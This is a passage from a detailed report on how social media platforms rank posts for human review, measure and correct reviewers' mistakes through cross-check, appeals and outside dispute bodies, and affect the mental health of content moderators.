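| Possible call to attack a shop | 30% | 10 | 5,000 | 60 seconds | 15,000 | 250 |
| Long video with a false cure | 60% | 3 | 40,000 | 600 seconds | 72,000 | 120 |

The photo is the most certain violation but the least useful of the three to review. The video would do the most harm in total, but it takes ten minutes to watch. In the same time, a reviewer could check ten posts like the possible call to violence and prevent 150,000 units of harm, about twice as much as by reviewing the video. If there were only one such post, the reviewer would spend a minute on it and then start the video.

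The ranking depends on numbers that nobody can measure exactly. The severity scale is a judgment about which harms matter most. If the platform rated the false cure at 7 instead of 3, the video would come first. A reviewer decides whether a post breaks a rule only after it reaches the top of the queue. The expected views are a forecast that the software has to revise while the post waits.

Meta estimates the chance of a violation using many models, some that its staff wrote by hand and others that learned from data. These models may disagree, and a score of 0.8 from one may indicate less risk than a score of 0.6 from another. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta combines their scores. The system rescales each model's scores using reviewers' decisions, so that reliable models count for more, and keeps adjusting the scales because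 the most reliable model changes as violation trends change. According to Lykouris and Weng, it then uses the highest rescaled score as its estimate of severity. Meta has deployed this method at scale, whereas QUEST's results come from simulations.

A platform can also favor posts on particular subjects. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that multiplied a post's predicted views by an extra weight if it seemed to concern civic affairs, health or COVID-19. With a weight of four, reviewers reached many more of the widely seen posts on those subjects, achieving at least half of the largest gain possible with any weight. They reached only a modestly smaller share of widely seen posts overall. Raising the weight further brought smaller additional gains on the favored subjects and greater losses on other posts.

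The simple version of review value assumes that a post stays up unless a reviewer removes it. If software can also remove posts on its own, reviewers may be more useful on the posts it is unsure about. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses a benchmark to compare sending reviewers the posts that a model rated most toxic with sending them the posts it was least certain about. Choosing by uncertainty scored more than 30 percentage points higher on a measure of how efficiently reviewers were used, and it did better with several models and at many levels of review capacity. Where only a person may remove a post, the study suggests sending reviewers a mixture of the two, because clear violations would otherwise stay up.

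### Why waits grow so quickly near full capacity

Makhijani and colleagues give an example of how much delay depends on reviewers' spare time. Reviewers in Texas handle queue A, and reviewers in India and the Philippines handle queues B and C. The company considers moving queue B to Texas, perhaps because of time zones. The move would raise utilization, the share of available time that reviewers spend on jobs, by about three percentage points.

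| | Reviewer hours available | Hours of work | Utilization | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

The hours come from historical data and the turnaround times from the simulation. The Texas reviewers would have only 3% more work, but the average job would take more than 22 minutes to get a decision instead of about three.

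Waits grow like this because posts arrive unevenly. Suppose a news event gives a team of 100 reviewers ten extra hours of work. At 96.4% utilization, the team has the equivalent of about three and a half idle reviewers, who clear the backlog in just under three hours. At 99.6%, it has less than half a reviewer to spare, and the backlog lasts almost a day. More bursts will probably arrive before it clears. In the simplest models of a queue, the average delay is inversely proportional to the spare capacity. Spare time in the Texas example falls from 59 hours to 7, so by that rule the delay should be 8.4 times as long, which is close to the simulated result.

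Facebook still needs a simulator, because the textbook results assume that posts arrive at a steady rate, that there are enough reviewers to keep up, and that the cost of waiting is known from the start. Makhijani and colleagues say that none of these assumptions holds at Facebook. Utilization is also hard to measure. The company can estimate when reviewers are inactive from their mouse and keyboard use, but an error of three percentage points would be as large as the whole change in the Texas example.

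How much a delay matters depends on when people see the post. If a post gets half its views in the first four hours, half of the rest in the next four, and so on, removing it after four hours prevents half the views. Removing it after 12 hours prevents an eighth, and after a day less than 2%. For such a post, the three-minute turnaround in Texas lets through about 1% of the views and the 22-minute one about 6%. This loss is tolerable for most posts, but not for a threat of suicide, where a few minutes may matter more than how many people see the post.

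For urgent cases, QUEST includes a formula that ranks each job by its chance of needing escalation, plus a bonus that grows with its waiting time. Lowering the bonus gets reviewers to the urgent jobs sooner, but more of the other jobs miss their deadlines. Facebook used the simulator to look for an acceptable balance.

At 99.6% utilization, every job still gets a reviewer eventually. When work arrives faster than reviewers can finish it, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts, and reviewers never reach the jobs at the bottom of a ranked queue. Jobs at the top may still get a decision within minutes. A short average turnaround can therefore be misleading if it counts only finished jobs.

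### Deciding which posts should join the queue

One way to control the backlog is to send fewer posts to human review. The usual rule sends those whose scores fall between two thresholds. Lykouris and Weng criticize fixed thresholds for two reasons.

Their first objection is that an average score doesn't show how much posts of the same kind differ. Suppose there are two kinds of post. Half of the first kind do one unit of harm an hour, and the other half do one unit of good. The average is zero, so these posts are as borderline as possible. Whether the software keeps or removes them, it loses an average of half a unit an hour per post. In the second kind, nine posts in ten do five units of good an hour and the tenth does 20 units of harm, as might happen with war footage that is usually news and occasionally propaganda. These posts do 2.5 units of good on average, so the software keeps them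 and loses an average of two units an hour per post because of the harmful ones. Reviewing the second kind is therefore worth four times as much, but a threshold based on the average would send reviewers the first kind.

The other objection is that post volume and the number of reviewers on duty change from hour to hour, so a fixed band will give reviewers more posts than they can handle on election night or too few on a quiet morning.

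Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the current backlog into account. It admits a post if the expected loss from leaving it to the software is at least as large as the delay that it would cause to others:

β × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the average loss per period if the software decides alone, and *ℓ* is the number of periods people will keep looking at the post. *Q*, the number of posts of the same kind already waiting, stands for the delay. The constant β converts one side into the units of the other. With two kinds of post and a lifetime of 500 periods, the paper's formula sets β at about 0.03. A post of the first kind above then joins the queue only if seven or fewer of its kind are waiting, and a post of the second kind only if 31 or fewer are. As the queue gets longer, the rule turns away more posts, and the software's decision on them stands.

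A simple case shows why turning posts away can help. Suppose one post arrives each period, a reviewer needs two periods on average for each, and every post is queued and reviewed in order of arrival. The queue grows by one post every two periods. After 500 periods it contains about 250 posts, and a new arrival has to wait another 500. If people stop looking at posts after 500 periods, the reviewer stays busy but reaches each later arrival too late to make any difference. Admitting only half of the posts would keep the queue much shorter, and the reviewer could decide most of them in time.

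Lykouris and Weng prove that reviewing everything and reviewing nothing can both do badly. In the worst case, the excess loss of either policy compared with an idealized system grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts. Under the new rule, it grows only with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts last 100 times as long, the excess loss is ten times as large instead of 100 times. They also prove that in some settings no fixed policy can achieve slower growth than this.

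In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two and recovered. The excess loss under the new rule stayed close to zero. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to the average arrivals and staffing in each period but ignored the actual length of the queue.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that reviewers never make mistakes and that the software correctly predicts how long each post will attract viewers. No platform is known to use the rule. The criticism probably also applies less to a platform that keeps reordering its queue by expected views, because posts that have lost their audience sink to the bottom and don't delay newer ones. Such a platform can admit too many posts to the queue without much harm to those at the top, although it still has to decide what happens to the rest.

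### Learning only from the posts that reviewers see

Meta says it trains its software on every decision reviewers make. It gives this as another reason for moving away from user reports, because many decisions on reports had done little to improve the software. But the software also chooses which posts reviewers see, which creates a problem known as selective sampling. If the software never sends reviewers a certain kind of post, its training data will contain no evidence of its mistakes on such posts.

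Lykouris and Weng give an example of how ranking can fail, using a queue of texts and a queue of videos. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the software starts with no data on videos. Texts attract viewers for longer, so a mistake about a text does more harm. The queue of texts is also always longer, and reviewers take the next post from the longer queue, so they never review a video. The software therefore never gets data on videos, treats them as harmless on balance, and leaves them all up.

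Optimism, a common remedy in machine learning, fails in this example. It treats an unfamiliar kind of post as if reviewing it were as valuable as the evidence allows. Even on the most generous estimate, reviewing one video prevents less harm than reviewing one text post. That estimate omits the main benefit, that a few reviews would teach the software to remove thousands of later videos. Lykouris and Weng prove that under this method reviewers will almost certainly never see a video. In their simulation of a similar case, about 38,000 videos arrived over 100,000 periods and reviewers saw none.

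The proposed solution is to reserve some reviews for learning. When it is uncertain whether a kind of post is harmful on balance, the software puts one example in a separate queue, and the next free reviewer takes that post first. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it can't crowd out other work. Once the uncertainty is resolved, the software stops sending examples of that kind. The number of these reviews grows only with the logarithm of time, so they take up a shrinking share of reviewers' work. In the simulation, this was enough for the software to detect early on that most videos were harmful.

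A platform could instead give some reviewers a fixed amount of labeling to do each day. This is easier to organize, but it takes the same number of hours even when more labels would barely improve the software or a crisis fills the main queue. Neither method replaces the random samples that platforms use for measurement, because platforms fill the reserved queue with posts that the software classifies with low confidence.

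Meta's deployed system also uses optimism to decide which posts to send, according to Lykouris and Weng, so it could have the same weakness. They don't show that it does, and their model is much simpler than Meta's system. The remedy also works only for kinds of post that the software can tell apart. If a new form of fraud looks like ordinary advertising, the software will classify it as a familiar kind and won't send extra examples for review.

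### When nobody knows how far a post will spread

All of these methods need a forecast of a post's audience, and such forecasts are often badly wrong. A video may reach millions because one celebrity shared it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies how to rank posts when this uncertainty clears up over time. Two of the four authors worked at Meta, which helped pay for the research.

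One paper describes three existing ranking methods and proposes a fourth. All four start from the chance that a post breaks the platform's rules, and three multiply that chance by some measure of the post's audience.

| What the rule multiplies by the chance of a violation | Status |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Deployed at LinkedIn |
| Views in the last period | Deployed at Meta |
| All predicted future views | Described in QUEST |
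| Views in the last period plus predicted future views, up to a cap | Simulated |

The first rule ignores the audience, and the second ignores what will happen next. The third has a less obvious weakness. In an example from the paper, one text and one video arrive each period, and there is time to review only one post. A text causes two units of harm in each of five periods. A video causes three units in its first period and is then equally likely to die out or to go viral and cause six units in each of the next four. The expected harm from a new video is 15 units, against 10 for a text, so both the second and the third rule always pick the video. Every text stays up, and together the texts cause 10 units of harm per period.

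It is better to wait one period to see whether the video goes viral. If it does, the reviewer takes it, and if it dies out, the reviewer takes a new text instead. Each video causes three units of harm while the reviewer waits, and half of the texts stay up and cause 10 units each, so the average harm is eight units per period. The same reviewer prevents more harm by not reviewing videos that would soon die out anyway.

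The cap in the fourth rule has a similar effect. A video with a 1% chance of getting 10 million views, and otherwise none, has an expected audience of 100,000, the same as a post certain to get 100,000 views. With a cap of 200,000, the video counts for only 2,000, while the post still counts for 100,000. If the video does become popular, its views in the last period quickly move it up the queue.

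Gocmen and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of this rule comes close to the best possible result in a large system with more posts than reviewers can handle. They tested the simple version on the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, with enough reviewers to check 1% to 20% of the queue. It reduced views of rule-breaking videos by at least 3.6% compared with the other rules, and it needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to match the second or third rule. The saving in hours is larger, probably because the last few reviewers on a shift work on posts with small audiences, so a platform can do without them with only a small increase in views of rule-breaking posts.

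These gains may not carry over to a real platform. The view counts were real, but the researchers assigned each video a random chance of breaking the rules, so about half of the simulated queue were violations. The advantage was smaller with simulated advertisements. A version given each video's actual future views did much better than the one that had to predict them, so most of the remaining loss comes from poor forecasts, not the ranking rule.

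Better forecasts would require knowing how many people would have seen the posts a platform removes, but removing a post prevents the platform from finding out. Platforms have complete records of views mostly for posts that broke no rule and for violations they missed. Gocmen and colleagues therefore train their forecasts on ordinary posts and assume that rule-breaking ones spread the same way. A platform could test this assumption by leaving some known violations up and counting their views, but that would expose users to them.

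## Making the decision and correcting it on appeal

When a post reaches the top of the queue, a reviewer decides whether it breaks a rule. Meta gives its reviewers at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor before they start. They then practice on a copy of the review system and get a report on which rules they apply accurately and which they need to work on.

### What the reviewer sees

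Meta's review tool shows each type of content in a standard layout. It highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organizations for the region, and pop-up notes explain what certain words mean and how they should affect the decision. Reviewers can also search the rules and the training material.

Companies publish rules that are too general for reviewers to apply quickly and consistently, so they also write more specific instructions. Mark Zuckerberg gave an example in a November 2018 note, a copy of which is in the correspondence of the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Facebook's rules banned content that glorified violence or celebrated suffering, and its internal guidelines listed 18 specific types to remove, including images of visible internal organs and of charred or burning people. Reviewers can agree much more easily on whether a photo shows internal organs than on whether it glorifies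 violence. But a war photographer's picture may also show internal organs, so the list needs exceptions, and reviewers have to use their judgment again to apply them.

The instructions work like a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. For a post about a banned organization, a simplified tree might be:

1. Does the post contain praise for the organization? If not, leave it up.
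2. Is the author reporting somebody else's praise? If not, remove it.
3. Does the author make that clear? If so, leave it up. If not, remove it.

The last step follows Meta's practice, as the company explained it to the Oversight Board (2022), which Meta created and funds to rule on selected disputes about its decisions. If an author's intention is unclear, reviewers remove the post by default. Meta prefers them not to infer intent, because different reviewers would infer different things. The rule makes reviewers more consistent, but it also makes them remove some innocent posts whose authors didn't state their purpose.

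Reviewers also lack context that ordinary users have. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* concerns a poem about politics in Argentina that a user posted in 2025 as a series of eight images. The second image contained slurs for gay men and trans women. Software sent that image to a reviewer, who couldn't see the other seven and removed it as hateful. The user appealed, and another reviewer upheld the removal. The Board asked Meta to show reviewers the whole post, and at the end of 2025 Meta was still assessing whether it could.

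Some bullying rules apply only if the target reports the post. But when several people report it, one report represents them all, and if that report comes from a stranger, the reviewer may not realize that the target has complained too. Sometimes the reviewer doesn't have the full rule. In an earlier case, the Oversight Board found that Facebook had put some internal guidance where reviewers could hardly find it. It took one user's appeal to the Board for the company to learn that reviewers weren't applying the guidance.

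Reviewers seldom have time to make up for these gaps. Facebook (2018) said it encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed, but *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary video reviewers at Google have fixed productivity targets. Google exempts its quality-control experts from these targets so they can watch more of each video.

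Companies may also set accuracy targets and have auditors re-check a sample of each reviewer's decisions. These scores are less informative than they look. Suppose the target is 95% and an auditor re-checks 50 decisions a week. A reviewer who is right exactly 95% of the time will miss the target in 46% of weeks, and one who is right only 90% of the time will meet it in 11%. It would take a few months of samples to tell the two apart reliably. The auditor's decision also counts as correct by definition, so a reviewer who notices something the auditor overlooked loses points.

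### How often reviewers are wrong

Zuckerberg wrote in his 2018 note that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. This figure is widely quoted, but he didn't explain how Facebook measured it, which types of content were worse, or how the mistakes divided between wrongful removals and missed violations.

In 2020, New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights used his 10% error rate to estimate that Facebook's reviewers made 300,000 mistakes a day, as Zee News' *Facebook content moderators make 3 lakh blunders a day* reported (a lakh is 100,000). The center had not checked any decisions itself. These figures imply about three million decisions a day.

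The center counted about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram together. If each worked 220 days a year, about 9,000 would be on duty on an average day, and each would make about 330 of the day's three million decisions, or one every 87 seconds. That is less than half the pace assumed in the earlier calculation of Facebook's ceiling. Three million decisions would cover only 0.15% of the two billion posts people made on Facebook each day in 2023.

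Newer figures on human accuracy are scarce. The Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurately people and software enforce the hate speech rules, in a form that allows comparison between languages. By the end of 2025, Meta had launched a first version of a new system for measuring precision and reviewers' effectiveness, but it had not published the results. The precision figures it does publish don't separate reviewers' mistakes from the software's.

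An error rate also combines mistakes with different causes. A tired reviewer may overlook a word or click the wrong button. Two careful reviewers may read the same rule differently, for example when deciding whether a joke attacks an ethnic group or mocks the people who do. Others may understand a rule but think it is a bad one. Zuckerberg wrote that the vast majority of Facebook's mistakes came from misapplying the details of its rules, and few from disagreement over what the rules should be. But his statement doesn't separate careless errors, which more time and rest should reduce, from differences of interpretation, which call for clearer rules.

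A platform could tell these apart by giving reviewers the same posts again. If a reviewer reverses a decision a month later without any new information, the original decision was probably a slip or a guess. If reviewers disagree with each other and each repeats the same answer, the rule is probably unclear. Written reasons would help too, but Meta requires reviewers to record only the rule they think a post breaks. In the case the Oversight Board decided in 2022, two reviewers had wrongly removed a news outlet's post in Urdu as praise for a banned organization, and Meta couldn't explain why either of them had done so.

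### Pointing reviewers to the right part of a video

Reviewers of long videos make some mistakes because they can't watch everything. At Google, they must check each video against hundreds of detailed rules and choose which parts to watch. Deodhar and colleagues tested software that estimates which segments break a rule. An early version covered seven rules and drew the estimates as a line graph along the video's timeline. A later version covered 18 rules, marked the most suspicious segments on the timeline, and let reviewers accept or reject each suggestion.

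The study involved 150 experts and 400 ordinary reviewers. One expert and two ordinary reviewers judged each video independently, and the researchers treated the expert's decision as correct. The table gives the results for videos in which the software had found something, and 13 to 20% of those videos broke the rules. The table's percentages are relative changes, so a 10% gain would raise a recall of 50% to 55%.

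| Comparison | Videos | Precision | Recall | Disagreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, compared with no hints | 3,319 | +4.2% | +3.6% | −15.7% |
| Marked segments added, compared with the line graph alone | 682 | +7.0% | +14.3% | −32.3% |

In an ordinary sample of videos, where violations were rare, the marked segments raised recall by less, 5.6%. With the line graph, reviewers also spent 14% less time on rule-breaking videos longer than ten minutes and 20% less on those longer than half an hour. They took slightly longer with marked segments than with the graph, but recorded 24% more violations per video.

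These reviewers seem to have checked the software's suggestions and kept looking elsewhere, though reviewers who get such hints may simply trust them. They accepted 35% of the suggestions, close to the minimum precision of 40% that the designers had set, and 56% of the violations they recorded didn't overlap with any suggestion. Deodhar and colleagues give only relative changes, so we can't tell from their results how often the ordinary reviewers were wrong.

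### Asking more than one person

Platforms can also reduce mistakes by having several people review the same post. How much this helps depends on why reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer is wrong about 10% of posts because of random slips. If three people review every post and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8%. Now suppose that reviewers always get 80% of posts right, but that the rest are so ambiguous that each reviewer has a 50% chance of being wrong. A single reviewer is still wrong about 10% of posts, and using a majority of three doesn't lower that rate.

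Extra reviewers don't help much either when they all lack the same information. This may be why the appeal over the Argentine poem failed.

Having three people review every post cuts the number of posts a staff can cover by two-thirds. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree takes fewer reviews. If each reviewer errs at random on 10% of posts, two reviewers disagree on about 18% of them, so the average post needs 2.18 reviews to reach the same 2.8% error rate as three reviews of every post. The 12 million decisions a day calculated for 2023 would then cover 5.5 million posts instead of 4 million.

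Reviewing each of 12 million posts once would still produce about 10.8 million correct decisions, twice as many as the more careful method. A platform with too few reviewers therefore has good reason to review only some posts more than once, for example those where a mistake would do unusual harm or where matching software will repeat the decision on thousands of copies.

### Extra checks for prominent accounts

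Meta gives posts from some prominent accounts extra reviews through a program called cross-check. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes how it worked in 2022. Meta kept lists of politicians, news organizations, celebrities, advertisers and other business partners. When software or a reviewer found that a listed account's post broke a rule, Meta left the post up and sent it to a regional team. If that team agreed, the post went to a more senior team, which could apply exceptions that ordinary reviewers were not allowed to use, such as allowing a rule-breaking post because it was newsworthy. Difficult cases could go up to the company's leadership, for as many as five reviews in all. Through the program, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta identified as breaking its rules reached people who could apply such exceptions.

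Under cross-check, a post stayed up as soon as one reviewer found it harmless, even if earlier reviewers had disagreed. Suppose a post gets two extra reviews, and each reviewer is independently wrong 10% of the time. A harmless post has a 1% chance of coming down, because both reviewers must be wrong, while a rule-breaking post has a 19% chance of staying up, because one mistake is enough. Meta accepted this imbalance, telling the Board that preventing wrongful removals of these accounts' posts mattered more than limiting views of violations, because of the "perception of censorship".

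The extra reviews also took more than five days on average for a listed account's post, but about 12 days for users in the United States and 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Since most people see a post while it is new, removal often came too late to do much good. The Board cites press reports that a soccer star posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video was viewed 56 million times before Meta took it down. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

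By early 2022, Meta had opened another part of cross-check to all users. Software picked out posts that Meta was about to remove and ranked them by the chance of a mistake, the sensitivity of the subject and the account, the severity of the penalty, and the expected audience. The regional teams had to deal with the listed accounts first, so they reached the other posts only when they had time. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty.

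When people reviewed posts from this wider group, they cleared 70 to 80% of them. The software had chosen these posts partly because they looked like mistakes, so the high rate doesn't show that most of Meta's removals were mistaken. But it suggests that many of the posts nobody had time to review were also harmless. For listed accounts, reviewers cleared between 30 and 90% of posts, depending on the period. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check was more accurate than its ordinary process.

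Another queue holds posts that Meta has removed but that may deserve a second look. The Urdu news post went into this queue, but nobody reviewed it because other posts had higher priority scores and, as the Oversight Board learned, fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers were working on the queue in mid-2022.

The Board recommended separate systems for accounts that matter for human rights, such as those of journalists, and accounts that matter to Meta's business. At the end of 2025, Meta was still considering this. It said its data systems could now produce figures on the program's mistakes, but it was still checking the figures and had not decided how to publish them.

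### Appeals and the people who make them

Everybody else usually has to appeal to get a second review. The DSA lets people in the EU complain to a platform about a removal or other restriction, or about a decision to leave up a post they reported.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed. Platforms now send the EU's public database about 3.8 billion statements every six months, which would be about 15 billion over two years at a constant rate. On that rough basis, users appealed about 1% of decisions and platforms reversed about 0.3%.

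People who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts are removed. Someone who has lost a harmless holiday photo has more reason to appeal than a spammer whose fake offers are removed all the time. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly, and decides every appeal correctly. The table shows how the reversal rate changes with the number of people who appeal against correct removals.

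| Wrongful removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Total appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 50,000 | 9,500 of 950,000 | 19,500 | 51% |
| 10,000 of 50,000 | 95,000 of 950,000 | 105,000 | 10% |

The error rate is the same in both rows, and in both, 40,000 wrongful removals are never discovered. Reversal rates on real platforms vary about as widely. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's analysis of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, found that TikTok reversed 46.2% of its decisions on appeal and YouTube 9.6%. Overall, platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they gave an outcome. These figures don't show that TikTok made more mistakes than YouTube, although Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA data to a self-graded error rate. YouTube may get more hopeless appeals. In those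 six months it reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", nearly all that large platforms reported.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, since the person who decides the appeal can make a mistake. And an appeal can fail even when the original decision was wrong, as the Argentine poem shows.

TikTok's reversal rate is hard to reconcile with the 97.6% accuracy that Mobile Marketing Reads reports for the company's automated decisions in the EU. At that accuracy, about 2.5 million automated decisions were wrong, but the reversal rate implies about 7 million reversals on appeal in the same six months. Some of the appeals presumably concerned human decisions, account suspensions and other restrictions, which the accuracy figure doesn't cover. The test of accuracy may also have been too lenient.

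Appeals also compete for reviewers' time. In a 2021 case, the Board asked Meta to prioritize appeals in which the user claims an exception to a rule. Meta was still assessing the request at the end of 2025.

### Outside bodies

Users in the EU who lose an appeal, or don't want to make one, can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

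That percentage exaggerates how often outside experts disagree with platforms, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows. The center is one of the largest of these bodies, and it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. It made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Users won 88% of cases when those rulings are included, but 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where the center saw the content.

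| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report a similar gap for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its completed cases but only 72.1% of those it examined on their merits.

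Even these lower figures come from disputed cases that users or organizations chose to bring, but they provide some evidence about particular rules. In disputes over hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe overruled 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. For misinformation, it overruled only 31% of decisions to leave a post up. Platforms may be enforcing their own hate speech rules too leniently, but campaigners against hate speech submit many of these cases and presumably choose clear ones.

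Platforms don't have to follow the decisions. User Rights found that TikTok handled posts in line with its recommendations in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. The process is also slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case.

Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that Meta's Oversight Board takes only selected cases, and that its rulings on them are binding but its recommendations about Meta's wider rules are not. Because the board chooses its own cases, it shouldn't be used to measure the accuracy of Meta's moderation. It is more useful for finding faults in the system, since the board can ask Meta how a decision was made.

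For example, Meta mistakenly added a Colombian cartoon about police brutality to the store of images that its matching software uses, and the software then removed copies of it across Facebook. According to Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*, 215 users appealed and 98% of them succeeded, but each success restored only one person's post. The copy in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) had three views and no user reports when it came down. On appeal, Meta upheld the removal but cited a different rule. Once the Board took the case, Meta decided that the cartoon broke neither rule. The company has since built a system that detects when stored images may be causing wrongful removals.

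### Why appeals seldom reveal missed violations

Someone whose post is removed normally gets a notice, knows the post better than anyone else, and wants it back. When a platform misses a violation, it has no decision to announce and often no one to notify. Only someone who has already reported the post can appeal against leaving it up, and that person may have little to gain from appealing.

Many people who report content go on to appeal. They filed nearly half of the complaints that Facebook received from EU users in the first half of 2025. But their appeals can't reveal harm that nobody reports.

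An appeal may be closed without anyone reviewing it. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a user who tried to get an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure removed. Nobody reviewed the appeal within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically and the image stayed up. The mistake became known because the case reached the Oversight Board, which overturned the decision.

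Organizations can do some of the reporting and appealing that individual users won't. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 illegal posts on five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, followed up with 134 complaints to the platforms, and took 50 cases to outside bodies. Three organizations brought about half of the disputes over posts left up that Appeals Centre Europe decided after seeing the post. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Most concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The number of missed violations found in a language therefore depends partly on whether anyone working in that language has the staff to look for them and dispute the platforms' decisions one by one.

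## Protecting the people who review

A platform that gets better at choosing posts for review also makes its reviewers' work harsher. Suppose a reviewer checks 800 posts a day and 0.3% of all posts break the rules. If the platform picked posts at random, the reviewer would see two or three violations a day. In a queue with 30% precision, the same reviewer would see 240, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour day. Over a working year of 220 days, the total would be about 53,000 violations instead of about 530. Doubling the queue's precision would raise the daily number to 480.

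Most of the 240 violations may be merely tedious. If one in ten is disturbing, the reviewer sees 24 disturbing posts a day, compared with one every four days under random selection. But software takes over the tedious work first, especially spam, so unpleasant cases make up a larger share of what people review. Ranking by severity then puts the worst of these first. Filtering does spare reviewers some repeat exposure, because matching software can remove copies of a known execution video without anyone watching it again.

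### Other sources of strain

Disturbing posts can cause secondary trauma, in which people who see or hear about others' suffering develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as flashbacks and nightmares. Working conditions add to the strain.

Speed targets put pressure on reviewers. According to Kenyan court records cited in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026), reviewers at Sama, a contractor that reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi, at first had 70 seconds for each item and later 50. That change would raise the number of items per hour by 40%, from 51 to 72, and the number of disturbing ones by the same proportion. Accuracy targets add pressure too. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites reviewers who found constant measurement of their accuracy as stressful as a quota.

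Secrecy makes it harder to get help. Reviewers in Nairobi signed agreements that typically barred them from discussing their work with family or friends. Many say they couldn't explain to a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

The jobs are also insecure. In 2020, outside vendors employed the overwhelming majority of Facebook's reviewers, according to NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* When a platform ends a contract, the vendor's staff can lose their jobs all at once. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after losing Meta's business in 2025. A union is asking a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the workers had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. In Nairobi, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs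 in April 2026 after losing work from Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

According to the court documents that Odongo read, reviewers earned about $2.20 an hour in Kenya and $18 to $20 elsewhere. The Kenyan workers also say they earned about 21,000 shillings ($163) a month. At $2.20 an hour, that is only 74 hours of work, so the two figures can't both describe full-time pay on the same terms. Each reviewer had medical cover of about 50,000 shillings ($390), which would not pay for much psychiatric treatment.

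### What surveys have found

No study has measured how common PTSD is among reviewers in general. Employers control access to their staff, and secrecy agreements discourage reviewers from talking to outsiders, so researchers have had to rely on anonymous volunteers, companies willing to pass on a questionnaire, or people who are suing.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed reviewers at an international company that moderates for the entertainment industry, and 160 of about 200 responded. Earlier surveys recruited anonymously online, which may have attracted people the job had harmed.

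| | Earlier online surveys | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe psychological distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The newer survey's high response rate limits how much self-selection could have skewed its results. If none of the roughly 40 people who didn't respond had moderate to severe distress, the rate of distress would fall to about 20%, and if all of them did, it would rise to about 40%. The lower rates fit the suspicion that distressed people were more likely to join the online surveys. But the newer group was also younger, mostly in Asia, and had spent an average of 21 months in the job instead of 52.

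Reviewers who saw distressing content every day, 29% of the sample, scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. Daily exposure was also associated with more secondary trauma. This pattern suggests that the material does harm, but the survey asked about content that reviewers themselves found distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more posts distressing.

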